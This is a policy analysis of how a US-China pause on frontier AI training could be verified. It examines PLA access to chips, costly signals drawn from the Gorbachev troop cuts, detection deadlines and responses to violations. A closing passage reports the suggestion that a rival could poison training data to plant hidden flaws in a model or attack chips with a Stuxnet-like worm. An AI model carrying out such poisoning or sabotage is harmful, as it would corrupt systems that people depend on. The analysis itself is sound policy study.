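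Kania later put more weight on the potential of military-civil fusion. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, called it a "consequential component" of Chinese strategy that might have the most effect in newer fields, including AI.

The 2% figure offers limited reassurance because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the leading AI labs were among the 2% of high-tech firms that do defense work, fusion would be nearly complete among the companies a pause would affect.

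Chinese companies have denied military ties. When the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against American targets, Alibaba called the accusation false. A developer could honestly say that it did not work for the PLA even though the PLA used its models. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that it has never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. The PLA can download Qwen just as easily. Open weights let the PLA avoid most of the obstacles that Kania and Laskai described in 2021, because a download needs no defense license and no cooperation from the company.

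The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

### If the PLA depends on the labs

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from commercial labs, not the government. They argue for chip controls because they expect anything that slows the labs to eventually slow the PLA. By the same reasoning, a pause at the labs would eventually slow the PLA too. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA turned to commercial suppliers because China's big arms makers have struggled to develop such technology themselves.

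However, the PLA can also draw on American models. Military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This technique, called distillation, produces small specialized models that run locally without the vast computing power needed to build a frontier model (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). If only Chinese companies paused, PLA researchers could keep training systems on the outputs of each new American model, so a mutual pause would slow them more.

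The PLA would also keep access to every model released before a halt. The foreword to the report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model was comparable in ability to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. The PLA could spend years finding uses for Zhipu's model without anyone in China training a stronger one. That would not break a pause on development, but Americans who had hoped a pause would hold back Chinese military AI might feel cheated.

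### If the work can move

The PLA has bought some computing power of its own. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen found that every main branch of the armed forces had sought advanced chips. The largest contract it documents, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology.

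That cluster is much too small for frontier training. $55 million would buy roughly 1,760 H100s at the Berkeley draft's price, and they would need 18 years to complete a frontier run of 10^27 operations. Tom's Hardware reports that when the New York Times asked Nvidia about the records, a spokesperson replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. Nvidia wants to keep selling to China, but the arithmetic supports its point. Secret purchases could be larger.

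The PLA can also rent computing power from commercial companies. WireScreen describes a contract of about $2.8 million under which military work runs on chips owned by Paratera, a commercial computing company. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 160 chips for a year. This is a trivial amount, but the military could rent far more in the same way without moving any chips out of commercial data centers. If it rented 5% of China's roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 95,000, enough to complete a frontier training run in about four months.

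A halt limited to companies would make it easier for the military to train AI, because it would free up chips and engineers. An inspector at DeepSeek could truthfully report that the company had stopped training while the data center it normally uses ran the same kind of work for a military customer.

Officials would find it harder to take over the engineers than the chips. Kania and Laskai thought coercion could extract a particular invention but could not sustain the cooperation among thousands of suppliers that most weapons need. Training a model falls between those cases. Officials could copy a finished model in an afternoon, but building a better one would take months of willing help from the developers. Still, a few hundred people at one lab are much easier to recruit or pressure than a whole industry.

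Nearly all the evidence that the PLA depends on civilian labs comes from years when it could download some of China's best models for free, so it had little reason to train its own. A civilian halt would give it one. For the first few months, the PLA's lack of chips and experience would probably slow it down, whatever its leaders wanted. After that, a rival would need to know where the civilian labs' chips and engineers had gone to judge whether the PLA was still slowed.

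A confirmed civilian halt shouldn't change a rival's view of the PLA very much. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing means to stop everyone and a 60% chance that it means to move the work to the military. Beijing would certainly halt its companies in the first case, and suppose there is an 80% chance it would also do so in the second. Confirming the civilian halt would then raise the rival's confidence that Beijing means to stop everyone from 40% to only about 45%.

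### How the American military compares

The American military also relies on commercial labs, and does so more openly. Kania and Laskai noted that Chinese experts consider the United States the most "fused" country. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, warned a Senate subcommittee that China's fusion policy channels commercial models into military use. Chhabra then urged Washington to bring the best work of every American frontier lab into the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

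In March 2026 a Chinese defense spokesperson criticized the United States over reports that the Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). An American company can refuse such a demand more easily than a Chinese one, because it can go to court or to the press. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, though it later sought other military work. But Chinese analysts could reasonably ask whether a pause by American companies would bind the Pentagon.

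### Three possible scopes

Negotiators could draw the boundary of a pause in three places.

| Who must stop | What a rival would have to check in China | What Beijing could still do without breaking its word |
|---|---|---|
| Companies only | Training at commercial labs | Train the same models in a state or military laboratory, perhaps on rented commercial chips |
| Companies and everything else under civilian state control | Also state-owned arms makers, universities and public computing centers | Train them at a military university or base |
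| Everyone, including the armed forces | Also chips at military sites | Use existing models, and train within the agreed limits |

A pause that applied only to companies would be the easiest to check, and Beijing would have the least reason to refuse it. It would have some value while the PLA had few chips of its own. But inspectors would also have to find out who was renting commercial chips, because otherwise the PLA could use them to continue its AI work, as rivals fear.

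The middle option may be the worst of the three, because Beijing would have to expose many of its military secrets and Washington still wouldn't know whether the PLA had stopped. China Electronics Technology Group answers to the civilian side of the government, so inspectors would enter its laboratories, including those that design military radars. The option would also cover Beihang University and six other universities with deep defense ties, because a civilian ministry oversees them. The National University of Defense Technology could continue its AI work because it belongs to the armed forces.

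Any boundary based on ownership would also be easy to evade. McFaul and colleagues often struggled to work out who owned a supplier. Some of the firms WireScreen found were shells with a single employee, and some had switched within a day from trading food to distributing AI chips. It would be safer to apply the limits to the chips themselves. If every large commercial data center had to show that nobody was using it for forbidden training, it wouldn't matter whether the customer was a bank, a university or the PLA.

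Only the widest scope would directly address the worry about the military, but it is also the hardest to check. The two governments might make checking easier by giving each military a fixed allowance of chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the gate of a base and count them there without going in, much as inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile plant.

A military allowed 2,000 H100-equivalents would need about 16 years for a run of 10^27 operations. Small research projects could continue within the limits. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, one PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to support research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The Berkeley draft's limit for an undeclared cluster is also 16 H100s. The allowance would have to shrink over time, however. If the computing power needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds a year, after three years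 those 2,000 chips could achieve the same result as the 10^27-operation run in about seven months.

An allowance would also limit only the chips that inspectors had seen arrive, and nobody outside China can say how many smuggled chips the PLA already has.

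## Which signals would cost a cheating state too much to send

Nobody outside China can count the chips its army already holds, so the Chinese government might try to prove its intentions by doing something that a government planning to cheat would avoid. Such a costly signal works only if an honest state would gain more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal, and a cheating state would gain less than it loses.

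Expense alone is not enough. In the earlier games, mutual racing was worth 2 and mutual restraint 4, so an honest state that persuades its rival to pause gains 2. A cheating state that does the same gets to race alone, which was worth 5 in the harder version, so it gains 3. If the signal costs both states the same, any price high enough to deter the cheater is too high for the honest state. A signal that costs the honest state 1 and the cheater 4 would separate them. (An honest state that dreaded advanced AI might value a mutual pause enough to outbid the cheater, but its rival would need some idea of how strong the dread was.)

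In practice, some honest states will refuse to send a good signal and some cheats will send it anyway. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that China's pause is real, and that 80% of honest states and 20% of cheating ones would take a certain step. If China takes it, the rival's confidence should rise to

(0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%,

which is past the two-thirds threshold. If China declines, it should fall to 14%. A statement that both kinds of state would make leaves it at 40%, which is why another speech by Xi would add so little. A rival that feared permanent subordination, and so needed to be almost 90% sure, would want a step that honest states were 12 times as likely to take as cheating ones, not four times.

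### Costs paid now and penalties that come later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs by spending something up front, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their hands by arranging a penalty they will suffer only if they go back on their word. Dismantling a data center would sink costs, while staking a government's reputation on a public pledge would tie its hands.

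In theory, tying hands is the better way to promise restraint, because a state that keeps its word never suffers the penalty for breaking it. But the penalty deters a cheater only if somebody is likely to discover the breach and able to punish it, and both are doubtful in a closed state.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more types of cost. Installment costs fall due over time, while the sender bears reducible costs up front but can shrink them later through its own actions. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a message more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A refundable deposit is roughly a reducible cost, since an honest state expects to get most of it back.

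In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI policy, where they thought costly signals had received too little attention. They classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, licensing requirements as sunk costs, accounting for the chips in data centers as an installment cost, and investing in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost. Their case studies covered military AI, democratic values in AI and companies' releases of language models, but not a pause.

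Signals sent in installments suit a pause particularly well. A state that dismantles one data center gives evidence about its intentions that year, whereas a state that admits inspectors every month has to keep bearing the burden, and its rivals will notice when it stops admitting them.

Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that a state can reassure a distrustful rival only if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. For example, a country that disbands tank divisions makes itself easier to attack. A country that wants only to be left alone may accept that risk in the hope that its neighbors will disband theirs too, but one planning an invasion would be giving up tanks it needs. The size of the step also matters, because a cheating state could take a very small step without giving up its plans, and an honest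 state may not dare to take a very large one.

### How the West read Gorbachev's troop cuts

Kydd applied the theory to Gorbachev, whose best-known signal came in a speech to the United Nations on December 7, 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth of the total, whether or not NATO did anything in return. It would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe. According to *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a dissertation on Soviet attempts at reassurance, the cuts went 20% beyond the most that Western negotiators had ever demanded. Moscow could end its halt to nuclear tests with a single explosion, but the cuts would take much longer to undo.

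American analysts had not expected Gorbachev to announce the cut. In an intelligence estimate two weeks earlier, they had predicted that Moscow would prefer negotiated cuts on both sides (National Security Archive, 2018). During the speech, a senior CIA analyst named MacEachin was testifying to a closed Senate committee hearing. He admitted that if his team had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy." They had struggled to get anyone to consider even a cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

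That surprise should have made the speech strong evidence, because American officials had evidently thought that the Soviet Union they knew would never do such a thing, but many of them barely changed their minds. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that a senior Pentagon official called the move "promising" but wanted to study what lay behind it, and that other military sources worried it would make NATO complacent. Brent Scowcroft, who became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser the next month, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetorical. A believable Soviet signal was itself a problem for officials like Italy's defense minister, who complained to an American envoy that a "sense of diminished threat" was infecting parliaments and making it harder to defend military budgets.

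The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* gave better reasons for doubt. It argued that the cuts were vague, would leave the Soviet bloc well ahead in tanks, planes and artillery, and almost certainly resulted from the worsening crisis of Soviet communism. The last reason is the strongest, because a hostile leader might have made the same cuts if the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army. In the example above, if 60% of cheating states would take the step for their own reasons, instead of 20%, the rival's confidence would rise only from 40% to 47%.

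The disagreement continued into the spring. In the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (April 1989), a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, some analysts thought Moscow just wanted temporary relief from the competition, and others saw a fundamental change of outlook. But they agreed on what to watch for over the next two or three years: real liberalization in Eastern Europe, the announced cuts carried out in full, and arms factories converted to civilian production.

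By October 1989, Moscow was about halfway through the period it had set itself and had withdrawn about half the promised units and equipment from Eastern Europe, according to the National Intelligence Council (1989). The analysts judged the withdrawal real and thought it would weaken the Soviet forces that remained. They also found that Moscow had not been fully open. It was expanding artillery battalions in the remaining divisions from 18 guns to 24, and the reorganized forces might eventually need another 2,000 armored troop carriers. These additions did not cancel out the cuts, but anyone who relied on the speech could easily have missed them.

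Bowen finds that American leaders understood that the speech was meant to reassure, but Bush began to revise his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. It is hard to say how much the meeting itself contributed, because by then the Berlin Wall had fallen and Moscow had not sent troops to save its allies. The first item on the analysts' April list had therefore already come true.

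After studying nine Soviet signals, Bowen concludes that American officials believed the ones for which Soviet leaders had risked their own political position, usually by opposing the army or powerful colleagues. In 1988 that risk also made it less certain that Gorbachev's policy would last. Bush's team thought he had made himself so vulnerable that opponents might overthrow him, and hard-liners did attempt a coup in August 1991.

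The documents also show why a sincere state might refuse to disclose information. A month before the speech, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, and that publishing the truth would ruin his new foreign policy. He was serious about disarming, but he refused to release the numbers because they would have made his country look worse than its rivals supposed. A Chinese leader who sincerely wanted a pause might hide the size of a smuggled chip stockpile for the same reason.

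### Who could punish a broken promise

Leaders usually bind themselves through audience costs, the political damage they would suffer at home for breaking a promise or backing down from a threat. A dictator with no opposition or free press would seem to face much lower audience costs than an elected president. The country-by-country estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* partly support this, linking a free press to higher audience costs even after allowing for the type of regime.

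But some dictators do have an audience in the officials around them. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 once the plotters were sure of the secret police's support, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterward. Officials can hold a leader to account if they can organize in secret and expect to survive the leader's removal. This possibility affects how foreigners judge the leader's word only if they can see that it exists.

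The record of military disputes from 1946 to 1999 is consistent with this. Targets had an estimated chance of about 27% of resisting a threat from a democracy, and about the same chance of resisting one from a single-party state. The estimated chance was 48% when one person controlled the threatening state's security services and appointments. Governments apparently took threats from single-party states about as seriously as threats from democracies, and took threats from one-man regimes much less seriously.

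China is a single-party state, but it has moved toward one-man rule. Xi had presidential term limits removed in 2018 and has purged many senior generals. If officials can't organize against him, foreigners have less reason to think anyone could punish him for breaking his word.

The bigger problem with using this research to judge a pause is that it is about threats. Audiences punish leaders who back down from threats because backing down looks weak. A leader who secretly broke a pause to overtake the United States would not look weak to the generals who knew, and the public would not know. Officials might be more likely to turn on Xi for keeping the promise while American companies pulled ahead than for breaking it. Audience costs could therefore make a Chinese promise of restraint less believable, even if they make a Chinese threat more believable.

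Jessica Weiss, a political scientist, argues that China's government can use nationalist protests to signal either resolve or a desire to settle. In a book summarized by NCUSCR (2014), a New York organization that promotes ties between the United States and China, Weiss compares protests that Beijing allowed with ones it stopped. Such protests are politically damaging to suppress and can turn against the government, so allowing them shows resolve by making a later compromise harder. Stopping them shows that Beijing wants a settlement badly enough to anger its own nationalists.

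Beijing allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 it prevented them after a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. Weiss told The Diplomat (2014) that preventing the protests helped reassure the Bush administration while the two governments negotiated the crew's release.

The method would work poorly for AI. Nobody is likely to march for larger training runs as people have marched over a bombed embassy, so Beijing would risk little by stopping such protests. It could silence commentators who called a pause a surrender, but a cheating government would do that too, since complaints would draw attention to the pause. The protests of 2001 also concerned a crisis that ended within days, whereas a rival would want evidence about a pause for years.

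A more promising approach is to look for steps that would hurt powerful people in China whether or not the government later broke its promise, as Gorbachev's military cuts hurt his generals.

### Six steps Beijing could take

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers three further questions to ask about any such step. Could a state send the signal without doing what it seems to show? Would the step mean something different in another context? Would its meaning change once states learned that it earned them credit?

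Publishing a chip inventory would expose an honest China's shortages and its smugglers. A cheating China would lose less, because it could leave out the chips it meant to use. The disclosure can't be reversed, but the list would soon be out of date. It is also easy to fake as long as public estimates of smuggled chips differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. An inventory would be more useful as a signal if it included serial numbers that foreign governments could compare with Nvidia's sales records. A state that had left out chips would then risk being contradicted whenever one of them turned up.

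Placing chips in third-party custody would require much more of China. It could ship them to a warehouse in a neutral country, or leave them running at home in buildings where a neutral operator controlled the power and the network. At the Berkeley draft's price of about $31,000 a chip, 1.4 million H100s would be worth $44 billion. If they lost a third of their value each year, a year in a warehouse would cost China about $15 billion. An honest state would lose that money too, so idle storage is a wasteful signal. It would be better to keep the chips serving customers under the neutral operator's control, because this would deprive a cheating state of its means of training while an honest state would lose little except control.

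China could not easily take back chips held abroad, and if the chips were sealed at home, breaking the seal would at least be obvious. It could cheat by handing over old or broken chips, but inspectors can test for that. It is harder to verify how many chips China kept. If it deposited 1.4 million H100-equivalents, public estimates of its total suggest it would still have between 100,000 and 1.4 million elsewhere, and even 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run. China would also worry that the United States might pressure the custodian, or ask a court to seize any chips that had reached China illegally.

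If China stopped building data centers, satellites could confirm it at the large sites. An honest state would lose capacity for ordinary AI services, and provinces would lose construction jobs. A cheating state would lose future computing power but could keep using every chip it already had. Builders could return within weeks, but a site that was still a field would take much longer to finish. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia took about 20 months from land clearing to its first running building. A cheater could also keep building small sites or rent computing power abroad.

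Overbuilding in China makes this signal weaker still. Rosa & Roubini (2026) report that China built too many data centers too quickly, that many of them stood underused, and that developers canceled some projects. Beijing had already responded by tightening approvals. A halt might therefore be ordinary economic policy presented as restraint, much as Gorbachev's critics suspected that he was cutting an army he could no longer afford. The halt would be more convincing if Beijing also stopped projects that were full of paying customers.

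An honest state that accepted resident inspectors would expose many of its commercial secrets and perhaps some political ones. A cheating state would have to move the forbidden work, with its chips and staff, away from every site they watched. It could expel the inspectors at any time, but its rivals would know. Inspectors would be hard to fool at the sites they watched but would not help with undeclared ones. Their main advantage is that China would have to renew the signal every day by letting them stay.

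An honest state would lose little by letting its AI researchers travel and speak, though some might take jobs abroad or talk about their employers' methods. A cheating state would be letting people who know about the cheating go abroad, where they could reveal it. In the earlier example, a secret known to 30 people had a 6% chance of getting out within a year. If travel raised each person's chance of revealing it from one in 500 to one in 100, the overall chance would rise to 26%.

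Beijing could confiscate passports again overnight. It could also fake openness by sending only people who knew nothing, or by keeping travelers' families at home. Rivals could make faking harder by naming the people they wanted to meet, such as the main contributors to recent models, and asking that their families be free to travel with them. The Soviet case suggests that rivals shouldn't expect too much from this. Moscow took the risk of letting Vladimir Pasechnik, the germ weapons scientist who defected in 1989, go to France on business, but others like him had said nothing for years.

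Either an honest or a cheating government could pass a law with heavy penalties with little difficulty. The honest one would lose some flexibility, but the cheating one could secretly exempt a laboratory or amend the law whenever it liked. The law would still show exactly what Beijing had promised and help frighten private companies into complying. It would become a real signal only when enforcing it hurt the government's own interests. If prosecutors closed a national champion such as iFlytek over an illegal training run, they would anger its investors and its home province, and a government that was only pretending to slow down would have little reason to do that.

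The table turns these judgments into numbers for a rival that starts at 40%. The percentages for honest and cheating states are guesses.

| Step | Honest states that would take it | Cheating states that would take it | Rival's confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with penalties | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| Chip inventory without serial numbers | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Halt to data center construction | 60% | 40% | 50% |
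| Resident inspectors at declared sites | 50% | 25% | 57% |
| Travel for researchers whom rivals name | 60% | 25% | 62% |
| Most known chips in third-party custody | 40% | 10% | 73% |

Only custody passes the two-thirds threshold, and that result depends on the least certain guess. If a quarter of cheating states had enough hidden chips to give up the rest with little loss, the rival's confidence would reach only 52%. Honest states are also more likely to refuse custody than any other step, so on these figures a refusal should lower the rival's confidence only from 40% to 31%.

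### Going first, and adding signals together

China would take a serious risk by putting its chips in custody or stopping construction while American companies kept developing AI. The downside of letting researchers travel depends much less on what the United States does. Steps like this are easier to take first, when neither government trusts the other enough to expose itself. Between 1985 and 1987, well before he cut the army, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, let more Soviet Jews emigrate and allowed more open debate at home. Western governments trusted him more as a result, although none of these measures limited weapons.

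The riskier steps would probably have to be mutual and gradual. If China and the United States each put a tenth of their large clusters into custody every month, neither would risk more than one month's deposit before learning whether the other had matched it. The early deposits would be weak evidence, because a state could make them and still cheat, but each further deposit would leave it with fewer large clusters to cheat with.

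Several signals are stronger evidence than one only if a cheating state would find it hard to send them all. Suppose China takes three steps, and an honest state is twice as likely as a cheating one to take each. If the steps are independent, the rival's confidence rises from 40% to 84%. But a state with one well-hidden site could publish a list that left it out, admit inspectors everywhere else and stop building new data centers. If any cheating state that took one of these steps would take all three, the second and third would add nothing, and the rival's confidence should rise only to 57%. A rival would do better to ask for steps that threaten a hidden project in different ways. For example, custody would take away the project's chips, and letting its staff travel would give them a chance to talk.

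Signals can also contradict one another. Imbrie and colleagues point out that a commitment is more credible when government and industry send matching messages. In July, Moonshot timed a major model release for the conference where Xi warned about losing control of AI. If a company released a major model during a pause, foreign governments would have to work out whether it had defied Beijing, had permission, or had finished the model before the pause began. Beijing could make such releases easier to interpret by declaring, at the start of the pause, which models its companies had already trained.

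## How much warning a violation would give, and what could follow

A state that took every one of these steps could still break its promise later. Its rivals would then have to find out while they could still do something about it, which was Nitze's standard for checking Soviet missiles. If the rival has stopped completely, what the violator gains before the rival restarts is

gain = pace × (time to detection + time to respond).

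Pace here means how many months of normal progress the violator makes in each calendar month.

Suppose the violator starts six months behind. Its rival discovers the secret work after four months and needs two more to restart its own labs. By then, the violator has drawn level if it worked at the normal pace. If it worked at twice that pace, it has made 12 months of progress and is six months ahead.

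A rival that had kept its trained staff together and its chips ready might restart in two weeks. The violator would still be a month and a half behind at the normal pace, and only three months ahead at twice the pace. OpenAI's labs could resume quickly in October because their pause had lasted only 11 days, but after a two-year pause many of the staff would have found other jobs.

The chips could serve customers until the labs needed them. But the reserve would also help its owner break out of the slowdown, and the other government could not tell which purpose it was meant for.

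Leaders need time to decide, too. Under the Berkeley draft treaty, the complaint, the explanation and the opening of a suspected site would take about a week even if the Council agreed to an inspection at once. Assessing ambiguous evidence would take longer.

A violator gains less under a slowdown than under a full stop. If the rival had worked at half speed throughout, the violator in the example would gain three months instead of six by working at the normal pace, and nine months instead of 12 by working at twice that pace.

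### How far behind China is

The six-month gap in the example is close to current estimates. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

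Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI's report said it was, but The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, notes that independent measures show a roughly constant gap, and suspects CAISI of a political agenda. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a British government finding that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

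China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. A gap of a few percent can mean a lag of several months. For example, Epoch's four-month gap was eight points on its index, about 5% of GPT-5's score and roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These comparisons use released models, so they may understate the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2.

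To keep its lead, a rival must discover the violation early enough to restart before the violator catches up. The time it has to discover the violation is the lead divided by the violator's pace, minus the time the rival needs to restart.

| Violator's starting gap | Violator's pace | Deadline if the rival needs two months to restart | Deadline if it needs two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Normal | 6 months | 7.5 months |
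| 8 months | Twice normal | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 months | Normal | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 months | Twice normal | Immediately | 1.5 months |

Monitoring from outside would probably be too slow for any of these deadlines, since even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might go unnoticed for a year or two. But a site that size has only about 5% of China's computing power and would have no new American models to copy, so it would be unlikely to keep up the normal pace. At a fifth of that pace, a violator would need 30 months to make up a six-month gap, and a rival that could restart in two months would have 28 months to find the site. A project that is large enough to move fast and still goes unnoticed would be more dangerous, as would one whose researchers have found a way to train with much less computing power.

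China would be worse off if the United States cheated. If the United States started with a six-month lead and the delays were the same, it would be 12 months ahead by the time Chinese labs restarted if it had worked at the normal pace, and 18 months ahead at twice that pace. China has no lead to protect, so its leaders would have to decide how much further behind they could tolerate falling.

### Whether progress has become seven times faster

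In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculated that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

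Loss and ability don't move together, so it would be a misuse of the METR figure to conclude that the violator in the example, at seven times the normal pace, would be three years ahead when its rival restarted. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that improvement came after pretraining, much of it from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on this later stage at all. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

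The new rate is seven times a very slow one, and two broader capability indices show no similar jump. On December 5, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, which could explain the mismatch (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues for a less dramatic explanation of the burst, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the burst may not last. The data come from one company and a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

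A doubling of the pace of progress has better support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Amodei thinks progress sped up drastically again from around the summer of 2026. If both countries double their pace, a six-month lead shrinks to three months without anyone cheating, and every deadline in the table gets shorter.

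The pace after a breakout also depends on what researchers did during the pause. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that labs under a limit on pretraining would use the time to find better ways to train. A state could do the same under a pause that did not restrict research, then use everything it had learned in one secret run. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of better training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A warning time that is adequate now might be too short by then.

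### From test scores to military power

An average gap of seven months can hide large differences between tasks. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind them in hacking when British and American government testers examined it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The best American models also exploited flaws in browser software to run their own code on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

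Even these results are weak evidence about war, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An army also has to buy, test and learn to use a new system, and Bauschard's objection about factories and logistics applies here too. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost many industries and services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A country with a slightly weaker model in wide use could benefit more than one with a better model in a few laboratories.

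Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is even further removed from military power. A lead in AI would probably bring an advantage soonest in hacking, because an attacker can use a new model without building anything.

### Restarting the labs

Resuming work is the most believable threat a rival can make, because it would want to do so anyway once the other side had cheated. Whether that deters cheating depends on how soon it happens. In the repeated version of the earlier game, a cheater earned 5 instead of 4 until its rival responded, and 2 from then on. If the response takes n rounds, and the cheater values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, keeping the promise pays only if

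δⁿ ≥ 1/3.

If each round lasts a month, and detection and response together take six months, a state will be deterred from cheating only if it values each month at least 83% as much as the month before. If they take three months, 69% is enough. In either case, the threat of a response would not deter a leader who expected a few months' lead to settle the contest for good.

The United States might recover quickly after a late start. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States' real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. If a violator were six months ahead and moving at twice the normal pace, a rival that restarted at three times the normal pace would catch up in six months. But nine times the chips will not produce nine times the speed. Parrack also considers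 whether China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American companies had equal shares, each would have less than twice the computing power of the pooled Chinese project.

### Chips and trade

Washington could respond to a violation by cutting off more chips, but it already withholds many of the best ones, so it can't use those as a threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as torn between bargaining over export controls and enforcing them strictly, with a middle path more likely. If Washington relaxed the controls as part of a deal, it could later threaten to reimpose them.

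A chip cutoff would also take effect slowly because China would keep every chip it had, and the deadlines in the table are a few months at most. The threat would be more useful against a violation that needed years of new hardware. China can also use export restrictions as a threat, and it restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2025.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose a broader form of pressure, the threat of throttling trade. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to make this threat to get a mutual deal.

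If China cheated, Washington could restrict trade in stages, which would affect far more of the Chinese economy than chip controls do. The restrictions would also hurt American companies and consumers, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep them up. If Washington used the same threat to get an agreement signed, and Beijing signed to protect its exports, the signature would be little evidence that Beijing wanted a pause. Its rivals would then have to rely more on inspections.

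### Sabotage and theft

AI Frontiers argues that if a country refused inspections or later expelled the inspectors, its rival could still gain time by slowing it down through force or stealth. The rival could sabotage key chip suppliers, poison training data to plant hidden flaws in a model, or attack the chips with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It could also steal the violator's methods and make up much of the lost ground at once.

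To sabotage a project, attackers would have to know where it was and find a way in. A government with that much access might well have detected the violation early, so sabotage is least useful against the secret projects that are hardest to find.

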